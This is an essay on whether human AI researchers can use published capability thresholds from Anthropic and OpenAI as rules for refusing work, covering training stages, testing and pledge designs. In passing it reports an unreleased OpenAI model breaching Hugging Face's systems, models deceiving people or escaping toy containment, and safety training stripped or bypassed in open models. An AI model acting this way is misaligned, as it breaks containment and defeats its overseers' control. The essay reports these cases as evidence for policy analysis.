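# Dangerous-capability thresholds as grounds for researchers to refuse work on AI models

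## What capability thresholds measure and what a refusal rule needs

A capability threshold is a published description of something an AI model might be able to do. Once a model meets it, the developer is required or advised to act, usually by adding safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, publish thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. OpenAI also publishes thresholds for cyberattacks. The companies wrote these thresholds to govern their own conduct, but a researcher could use one as a refusal criterion, a rule adopted in advance for which work to decline. The researcher might stop when their employer declares that a model has crossed the threshold, or refuse earlier, before training begins. Others would stay in their jobs and put their effort into safeguards and into a slowdown that all developers join.

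An engineer at OpenAI might vow not to help build a model that can attack well-defended computer systems without human help. But nobody can test a finished model until it exists, so the engineer could spend months on the code that trains the company's next model, and do much of the work the vow forbids, before tests show that the model has this ability. Events in August 2026 came close to this. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests on its unreleased model Astra, it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability it tracks. It gave Astra that rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

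### The stages of making a model

Research leads and infrastructure managers first plan how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how many chips it will need. They often train small models to estimate how much better a larger one will perform. Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data during one continuous run that lasts weeks or months. Data engineers, model architecture specialists and the engineers who keep thousands of chips working together do most of the pretraining work.

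The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as repairing software, and a grading program rewards the attempts that succeed. Staff at this stage build the tasks and the graders. Someone who writes computer security tasks contributes to a model's hacking ability more directly than most colleagues. During both kinds of training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that testers can examine.

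A different group usually does the evaluation. Biologists, security specialists and others design the tests, and engineers work on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out what a model can do. Internal use begins when staff get access to the model for their own work, including work on its successor. The last stage is release to customers, for which product and safeguards teams build the filters and monitoring.

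Most of the formal tests fall late in this sequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's thresholds, requires automated tests before deployment for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. The same requirement covers any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. OpenAI also tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

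Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than its predecessors, the company must publish within 30 days of recognising this. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use, as its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes. The October 2024 version of the policy tied assessments more closely to development. It called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or after six months of improvements made since pretraining.

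The stages overlap, and much more training can follow a test on one checkpoint. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller runs and tests. The engineer with the vow could not have undone earlier work on Astra, but could still have declined to work on the larger run. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was grouping its safeguards under research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a person might stop work at any of these stages.

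### The published thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, replacing version 3.1 from April. OpenAI's framework is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026. It also judged Astra by the framework's cyber threshold. In August, the company said it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

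OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table paraphrases both companies' thresholds.

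| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: the model replaces the rare expertise that now holds back their development. | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create known threats. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved. |
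| Cybersecurity | None | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. |
| AI research | The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that likely include automated research. | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, by the standard of 2024. | The model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time that 2024 progress took, for several months running. |

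Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so an Anthropic employee who made the same vow as the engineer at OpenAI would have to borrow a competitor's wording. Anthropic does have a threshold that OpenAI's levels lack. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, such that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. Part of that threshold concerns how a company uses a model, which employees can see without waiting for a test. Google DeepMind (2025) publishes similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains.

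OpenAI and Anthropic attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and under its framework it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice. Anthropic pairs each threshold with its own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Since a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Earlier versions of the policy tied capability thresholds to a graded set of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), but Anthropic now uses that term only for protections it already maintains. A researcher who cites one of these thresholds as grounds for refusal can therefore use the company's description of the danger, but still has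 to decide that crossing the threshold is reason to stop work.

The research thresholds measure the rate of progress. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. A year at double pace would therefore have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since that does not necessarily double progress. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster acceleration.

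OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one. The measures differ, since OpenAI counts the time between model generations and Anthropic counts overall progress in a year. Still, two researchers with the same fear about self-improving AI could refuse work at quite different points if each adopted their employer's wording.

### From a threshold to a test score

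To judge whether a model fits one of these descriptions, OpenAI uses automated tests that measure proxies for the ability in question. For each test it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The testers try to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model by using its strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, often called a helpful-only model.

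The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group weighs the scores with other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold still takes judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers write 200 questions on diagnosing failed laboratory procedures. Specialists answer half of them correctly, and the company sets its indicative threshold at 50 per cent. A model that gets 108 right scores 54 per cent and passes the threshold. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 47 to 61 per cent. The same model could score below the threshold on another 200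 questions of equal difficulty.

More questions would shrink that interval, but they would not show whether a score of 50 per cent means that a novice could make a weapon. The capability threshold describes a real-world outcome that nobody can responsibly test by experiment. OpenAI's biological tests instead cover the information a weapon-maker would need at five stages, from the first idea to release, and whether the model can work with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials. A model that does well on these tests might still be of little use to someone without practical laboratory skill. It is also possible for a model to score poorly and yet help in a way the test designers did not think of.

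The baselines require further estimation. To apply OpenAI's High level in biology, someone has to judge what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons involves a similar comparison, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without fixed baselines, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last, and no model might ever count as crossing the threshold. But fixed baselines also make the threshold harder to check as the baseline years grow more distant.

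Anthropic has moved away from fixed scores. Its first policy, of September 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It argued that preset tests could miss emerging risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic goes further in its current policy, stating that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will be decisive. These reasons are sensible, but the change leaves employees without a fixed score to check a model against.

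### Five requirements for a refusal criterion

A company can use a safety policy to decide how to handle a model that already exists. A refusal criterion has a narrower purpose, which is to let one person decide in advance which task to turn down. That purpose creates five requirements, none of which appear in either company's policy. They apply equally to criteria a researcher might set without any published threshold.

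First, the refuser must be able to apply the criterion before contributing. How well a threshold meets this need depends on the person's job. A test on the finished model comes too late for a pretraining engineer, but in time for someone who would build the release version or work on the next round of reinforcement learning. Thresholds that allow for forecasts can also help. Anthropic's research threshold counts a doubling that the company observes or expects. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Such an announcement can reach people before they start work on those models.

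The refuser must also be able to tell whether the condition holds. For a rule such as "no work on a training run above a certain size", many engineers would know this from their daily work, although a company can restrict even that information to a small team. A rule based on a capability threshold depends on test results and on the judgement of the people who interpret them. A refuser who can see neither has to trust the employer's announcement.

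The published thresholds also vary in how specific they are. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or how many hardened systems make "many". The clause about a fifth of the 2024 development time is far more exact, but it is met only after the faster pace has lasted several months, and OpenAI itself labels it a lagging indicator. The company's leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could give earlier warning but is much harder to define precisely. A researcher who relies on the more exact clause would therefore have to wait longer for it to be met.

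A fourth requirement is that the employer cannot easily change the threshold. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In October 2024 it replaced the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, with a "checkpoint" that triggered more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it had originally had in mind did not warrant them. A researcher who had promised to stop work at that threshold would have found that Anthropic no longer treated it as one.

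The 2026 changes were smaller, and they made the threshold easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered significant help towards causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May revision lowered the scale of harm to damage comparable to the pandemic's, but raised the capability required. The model must now enable a well-funded team to do from start to finish what would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists.

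Anthropic changed the research threshold twice. The February version described compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and that the April text ruled out that reading. In July the company added a second baseline, so that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it had seen without significant help from AI. It also clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Nothing in the record suggests that it was trying to escape its own rule, but even a well-founded revision changes when anyone who has promised to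 stop at the threshold must do so.

A researcher can partly guard against this by adopting a dated text, such as OpenAI's Critical definition for cybersecurity as it stood on 15 April 2025. The protection is only partial because the company's testers will report against whatever version is current. Once the two versions differ, the researcher has to judge alone whether a model meets the old one, using evidence that they may not have access to, as discussed under the requirement about observation.

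Finally, a refusal rule needs a criterion that colleagues share. An employer can usually reassign one person's work, so a single refusal may change little except who does the task. A refusal by most of a specialised team is much harder to work around. Published thresholds help because everyone in the company can read the same words, and management has already agreed in public that the ability they describe is dangerous. A researcher who proposes a different line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, first has to persuade colleagues that crossing it matters.

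## The case for refusing at a published threshold

A researcher who takes this position keeps building AI models until their employer announces that one has crossed a named capability threshold, or that the employer can no longer rule this out. From then on, the researcher declines certain work, such as training a stronger successor. The promise requires no sacrifice until that day, and someone who expects AI to do a great deal of good can still make it. An engineer can object to models that can break into power grids without objecting to ones that translate letters or check proofs.

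Managers can also dismiss a private worry about "dangerous AI" as vague, but it is harder for them to dismiss a danger that their own company has described in a published threshold. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so an engineer who refuses to work on one before then is only asking the company to keep its promise. The argument weakens once the safeguards exist, because OpenAI and Anthropic treat a threshold as a reason to add protection, not to give up the capability. A researcher who means to stop for good needs a further reason, for example that no current safeguard could contain such a model.

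A published threshold can also give researchers at rival companies a shared point at which to refuse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most of these policies describe dangerous capability thresholds, so an engineer at Google DeepMind and another at OpenAI could refuse at roughly the same point without having met. This works best for biological and chemical weapons, where the companies' thresholds are similar, and badly for cyberattacks, because Anthropic has no threshold for them.

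### If-then commitments

The idea is to decide how to respond to a danger before it arises. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* recounts that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended such "if-then commitments" in a 2024 article in the journal *Science*. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company commits that if a model has capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place, and that it will delay release or development if it needs time to build them.

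In Karnofsky's main example, the capability that triggers the commitment is advising an attacker so well that the attacker has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the attacker might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 per cent. The commitment then requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology contains no comparable figures, so a researcher who wanted a more precise rule could borrow Karnofsky's. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.

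Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than testing. The same reasoning applies within a team, where a sceptic can promise to stop at a threshold because they don't expect a model to ever reach it.

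A company can carry out both halves of such a commitment, but a researcher controls only their own work, so the personal version is "If my employer finds that a model has capability X, I will not do task Z until safeguards Y exist." Making the promise early also protects researchers against changes in their own judgement. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that staff publicly name "yellow lines", at which they would seriously consider changing course, and "red lines", at which they would do it. They also advised staff to live well below an AI company's salary and keep friends outside it, so that neither money nor friendships would stop them from changing course. In August 2026 the blogger lovkush went further in *When would you leave Anthropic?*, arguing that employees who fear a catastrophe are obliged to publish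 their red lines regularly and say whether they would leave.

Informal red lines have a discouraging record. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what a cautious person might have written in 2020: pause if a model appears to deceive people, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or shows some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done these things, and development went on. This suggests that people easily get used to what would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write the promise down early. It is not evidence that people break such commitments, because nobody had signed one. An early line can also end up in the wrong place, since "some ability to act as an agent" now describes ordinary commercial products. Published thresholds are less exposed to this problem when they describe the harm itself, such as a novice making a weapon, instead of an early sign of it.

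A commenter on the treaty proposal asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. The question is awkward for researchers who would refuse only at the threshold, because they help build every model up to that point. Karnofsky's answer for companies was that they should leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

### Refusing the next run

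The buffer is one reply to the complaint that a test on a finished model comes too late. Another is that companies develop AI through a sequence of training runs, so when testers find that one model has crossed a threshold, researchers can still refuse to start the next run, to continue reinforcement learning on the same model, or to remove its safeguards.

Anthropic built this sequence into its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give early warning, and Anthropic aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the weakest model that would trigger the warning and a dangerous one.

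Suppose the warning comes at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, the company tests a model at 99 units, sees no warning and trains on until the next test at 396. The warning comes late, but effective compute would still have to grow by about half (600 / 396 ≈ 1.5) to reach the danger.

If a model set off the warning and the security measures for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. Otherwise it would pause training and study whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, the company would not resume until it had defined that level and put the security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that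 it could afford a pause. A pretraining engineer could adopt this as a personal rule and refuse to continue a run after a warning until the security measures exist.

Anthropic aimed for the sixfold gap but had not measured it, and it acknowledged that a partly trained model might do worse on tests because it had not yet been fine-tuned. Its current policy sets deadlines mainly by the calendar and by model releases. A researcher who wants a buffer now has to build it into their own rule, for instance by stopping work when their employer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra in August 2026.

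What a researcher can still refuse depends on how far the model has come:

| Stage at which the finding comes | Work a researcher can still refuse | What refusal cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Partway through pretraining | Continuing the run, or preparing reinforcement learning for the model | The saved checkpoints, and the code and data behind them |
| After pretraining | Writing tasks and graders, especially in the dangerous area | A base model that others can train further |
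| During reinforcement learning | Longer or larger runs, and new tools for the model | The skills the model has already learned |
| Internal use | Using the model to design its successor, or giving more staff access | What colleagues have already learned or built with it |
| Before release | Preparing the product, offering fine-tuning or publishing the weights | The risk that someone steals the model |
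| After release | Weakening filters and monitoring, or training the successor | Harm that users have already done |

The most useful refusal depends on the threshold. A model that speeds up AI research is dangerous largely because of the models it helps to create, so refusing to train its successor addresses the main risk. In biology, a terrorist could use the model that already exists. Refusing to train the next model would do little about that, but refusing to weaken the filters or publish the weights could help a great deal. Karnofsky points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

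Safeguards also cost money, which gives companies a reason to trim them. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If managers decided to cut that cost, the engineers who would have to change the monitoring system could refuse.

OpenAI's response in August suggests that a company can separate the work that some staff refuse from the work they accept. After one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reviewed each affected research workload to decide which could safely resume. Many Astra workloads stayed paused, and safety and alignment work moved to the more secure systems first. But OpenAI continued smaller reinforcement learning runs while it delayed the largest one, which shows that a promise to refuse "the next run" can be ambiguous.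 Small runs can provide evidence about safeguards, but they can also help engineers prepare the large one, so the promise has to specify which runs it covers.

A researcher who refuses one run, instead of resigning as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic according to Fortune (2026), also keeps their job at the company and can refuse the next run.

### The conditional pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a pledge that would let researchers who feel powerless alone stop together. They would promise to leave their work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading company signed the same pledge. The post left both numbers open and listed seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

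Signatories would not have to resign. They could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The author based the proposal on a moratorium in synthetic biology, in which researchers voluntarily stopped work on "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

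The plan would start with a survey to find out whether employees would sign any version of the pledge and what holds them back. If enough were willing, a secure website would collect signatures under real names, keep the names secret until the condition was met, and publish a running total for each company without identifying the company. The author expected some benefit even if the halt never came. A large total would show that many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice to slow development, and a small one would undercut the argument that the industry can regulate itself.

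The pledge takes effect when enough people sign, whatever the models can do. Suppose three companies each have 1,000 model developers, and N, the number of signatories required at each company, is 100. Company A has 140 signatories, B has 110 and C has 60. Nobody stops work, because C is 40 short. That would still be true if A announced the next day that its newest model could attack well-defended systems without human help.

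Suppose the signatories had instead promised to stop when any of the three companies declared that it had crossed a threshold on an agreed list. All 310 would then stop capability work when A made its announcement. The threshold could also prevent a badly timed halt. Under the head-count pledge, if C recruited its missing 40 people in March, 350 people would stop work until September, even if no company was close to building a dangerous model. If A then crossed the threshold in November, the pledge would have expired and many signatories would have used up their savings.

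Replacing the head count with a published threshold also has drawbacks. The head count guarantees that every company loses at least 10 per cent of its developers, so signatories need not fear that a rival will carry on at full strength. Under the threshold rule, A loses 14 per cent and C only 6 per cent. The threshold rule also gives employers some control over the timing, since A's managers might put off an announcement to avoid losing 140 people. The halt in March might also have been worthwhile, because it could have delayed the dangerous model. Under the threshold rule, the same 350 people would have spent the spring and summer helping to build it.

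A pledge could require signatories to stop work only after a declared threshold crossing and only if each company had at least 100 signatories. Such a pledge would take effect less often, but it might attract people who doubt that a crossing is near. The author asked readers whether the condition should be different, and the proposed survey could ask employees about both versions.

The barriers the author listed apply to either trigger. Signatories could lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Researchers on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers in the United States to an employer, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Someone dismissed on the first day of a six-month halt would run out of time four months before it ended. Researchers in China might face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. The website would also have to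 check that each signatory worked at one of the companies without alerting the employer, and the author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Even the survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, which would require a university or similar partner.

A capability threshold would make some of these problems worse because signatories could have little time to prepare. With a head count, they could watch the totals rise and arrange savings or leave in advance, but OpenAI's finding about Astra came after only a few days of tests.

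One commenter questioned whether researchers matter enough for the pledge to work. If progress depends mainly on computing power and data, a company could lose many researchers and barely slow down. The commenter also wanted signatories to promise to work on safety during the halt, preferably on making models' reasoning easier to inspect. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the period in which a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.

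The same commenter worried about rivals that did not take part, and estimated how far behind they were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 160 points and Meta's Muse Spark had 155. If the leading score rises by 13.6 points a year, a five-point gap equals a little over four months (5 / 13.6 × 12 ≈ 4.4). The commenter put the companies they distrusted two to five months behind and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. The author's list already included xAI and Meta. But the estimate also limits K, because a rival that stays out and keeps up its pace could catch up well before a six-month halt ends.

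A head count also counts all signatories equally. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee who objected to Google's contracts with the US immigration agency ICE reasoned that a few hard-to-replace people might sway the company if they were ready to leave. By the same logic, ten specialists who keep a large training run going could have more effect than 100 signatories spread across other teams.

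### Performance against the five requirements

The position does best on the requirement that colleagues share the criterion. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) showed that many people in rival companies will sign a common text, although they did not promise to stop work. The next-run reply partly meets the requirement that a refuser can act before contributing, but it fails where the existing model can already cause the harm.

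OpenAI's framework can help researchers tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But the company's leadership can reject that recommendation, so a researcher who waits for an official announcement before refusing depends on leadership's judgement.

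Employers can also change the thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revision of its framework came just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Safeguards can change even if the threshold stays the same. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival. A researcher who adopts a specific dated version of a framework should therefore also write down which safeguards would be enough.

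Specificity is the requirement this position meets least well, and a dated text is no help if its wording is vague. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A researcher who refused work and tried to persuade colleagues would have the same difficulty. A commenter on *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a LessWrong post about red lines, expected such ambiguity to be normal, because AI advances through many small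 improvements and is much better at some tasks than at others.

A researcher can avoid some of the ambiguity by stopping as soon as the employer says it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. The researcher can then rely on a dated announcement instead of making a hard judgement about the model, but this can mean stopping very early. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 as a precaution. An employee who had refused all further capability work from that day would by now have been refusing for more than a year and a half, still without clear evidence that the first model covered by them had crossed the threshold. Waiting for clear evidence means stopping late, because by the time a long laboratory study ends, the company already has a more powerful model.

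## The case for refusing before training begins

A researcher who refuses before a training run starts can decide based on the plan for the run, without waiting for test results or interpreting ambiguous ones. The main argument for refusing this early is that researchers have lost most of their influence by the time testers can examine a finished model.

A pretraining engineer's work ends up in the model's weights, and the engineer cannot take it back after a worrying test result. Thieves may also steal the weights, which are files that anyone with access can copy. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor how people use the copies, revoke access to them or update their safeguards. The same applies to stolen weights. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the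 safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing power.

A company that secures a model's weights and postpones its release can still use the model internally. One employee's refusal will not stop colleagues from using it to design a successor. Harm can also occur before release, as when one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems.

The commercial pressure to use a model also grows once it exists. Suppose a company expects to spend $1 billion on training a model that will earn $1.5 billion. Before training, an expected loss of $0.8 billion from accidents and lawsuits would be reason enough to drop the project, because it exceeds the $0.5 billion profit. After training, the $1 billion is already spent, so the company compares the same expected loss with the full $1.5 billion in revenue and releases the model.

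Even a perfectly rational company would behave this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks AI companies also commit the sunk cost fallacy. In an interview with Bello (2024), *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*, he accused them of continuing because they have invested so much. Some of this pressure exists before training, since a company planning a large run has often already paid for the chips.

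The case for refusing before training is strongest when the danger is that terrorists could use the model, because once they can, refusing to work on the next training run does little about that danger.

### Russell's argument for designing safe systems

Russell's essay "Make AI safe or make safe AI?" contrasts two ways of developing AI. Developers who try to make AI safe build a powerful system and then correct its bad behaviour. Russell advises them to make safe AI instead, by starting from a design they understand well enough to show in advance that it will stay within set limits.

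The argument starts from how little anyone understands large language models. Russell (2023) explained in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that developers produce these models through quintillions of small adjustments and do not know how they work inside. Because the models learn to imitate human writing, they may also pick up human-like goals, and developers cannot find out which. Further training on human feedback reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them. Russell called such corrections "highly porous" and compared them to a nuclear plant that constantly leaks and frequently explodes.

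Russell gave Bello an example from research on LLaVA, a model that accepts both images and text. The researchers made 20 or 30 invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower, and the model then answered questions its training should have made it refuse. LLaVA is a research model from an earlier generation, so this is weak evidence about current commercial systems. But it shows that a model can keep an ability that safety training appeared to remove.

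In the same interview, Russell imagined a history of aviation in which companies bred ever larger birds until one could carry a hundred passengers. They then applied for a licence, even though the birds kept eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. Russell thought the regulator should tell the companies to come back with quantitative guarantees of safety. Engineers can give such guarantees for a skyscraper because, before anyone occupies it, they calculate what loads and winds it will withstand.

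These comparisons do not all support refusing before training. A drug company makes a medicine before proving it safe, and the law only stops the company from selling it without that proof. The bird breeders also had their bird before they applied for a licence. A researcher who uses these cases to justify refusing before training also has to argue that the finished model would be dangerous even without a release, or that no model of this kind could ever be proved safe. Russell comes close to the second claim, telling Bello that testing is "just the wrong way of thinking about this altogether".

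Russell's position would also require researchers to give up most work on large language models. He conceded in his Senate testimony that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival, or how to identify the earlier systems that could lead to them. Researchers therefore cannot pick out the few dangerous runs and refuse only those.

The alternatives are also immature. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, found only two papers on safety by design. Russell guessed in 2024 that the current approach would plateau. If he was right, refusers would have given up little, because the whole field would soon have needed new designs. But two years later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, so the approach does not seem to have plateaued.

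### How biologists draw lines in advance

In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues called in *Science* for scientists not to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Natural organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. The immune system recognises invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to detect such a bacterium. Nobody could make one at the time, and the group expected that to remain true for at least a decade.

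In July 2026 the restraint became official policy in the United States. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and explicitly includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category.

AI researchers would find it hard to draw a line like the one against making mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium is a distinct object, and scientists can stop short of making one while still studying mirror molecules that might become drugs. AI companies sell the models they make on the way to a dangerous one, and no clear boundary separates the last safe model from the first dangerous one.

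Most pathogen research resembles AI development more closely, because scientists cannot be sure what an experiment will produce. Since 2017, US policy has therefore relied on predictions. That year's framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required funding agencies to refer a proposal for extra review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. In 2023, Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the framework gave agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", which left room for subjective and inconsistent readings.

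Under the U.S. government's 2024 policy, an outcome was reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". The outcome did not have to be the most likely one, or even have a 50 per cent chance. Outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely did not count. The government's guidance on the policy gives the example of an influenza experiment that experts expect to weaken the virus but that might make it spread more easily. The experiment needs review because an accidental release of the more transmissible virus could do so much damage.

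In May 2025, an executive order suspended federally funded work of this kind and called for a replacement policy. The order defined dangerous research by its "potential" to cause disease and covered activities that "could result in significant societal consequences". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that it was unclear whether the distinctions in earlier policies would survive.

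The July 2026 policy, which replaced the 2017 and 2024 ones, uses two levels of probability. It bans funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if significant harm to society could follow. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes can receive funding only after an independent body has reviewed it. The test no longer includes the phrase "reasonably anticipated", but the policy's definition of "has the potential" repeats the 2024 wording about a non-trivial likelihood. The policy does not define "substantial risk", although that term now separates research that is banned from research that needs review.

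Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their review committees. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still showed a pause on all the projects the agency had identified as potentially dangerous.

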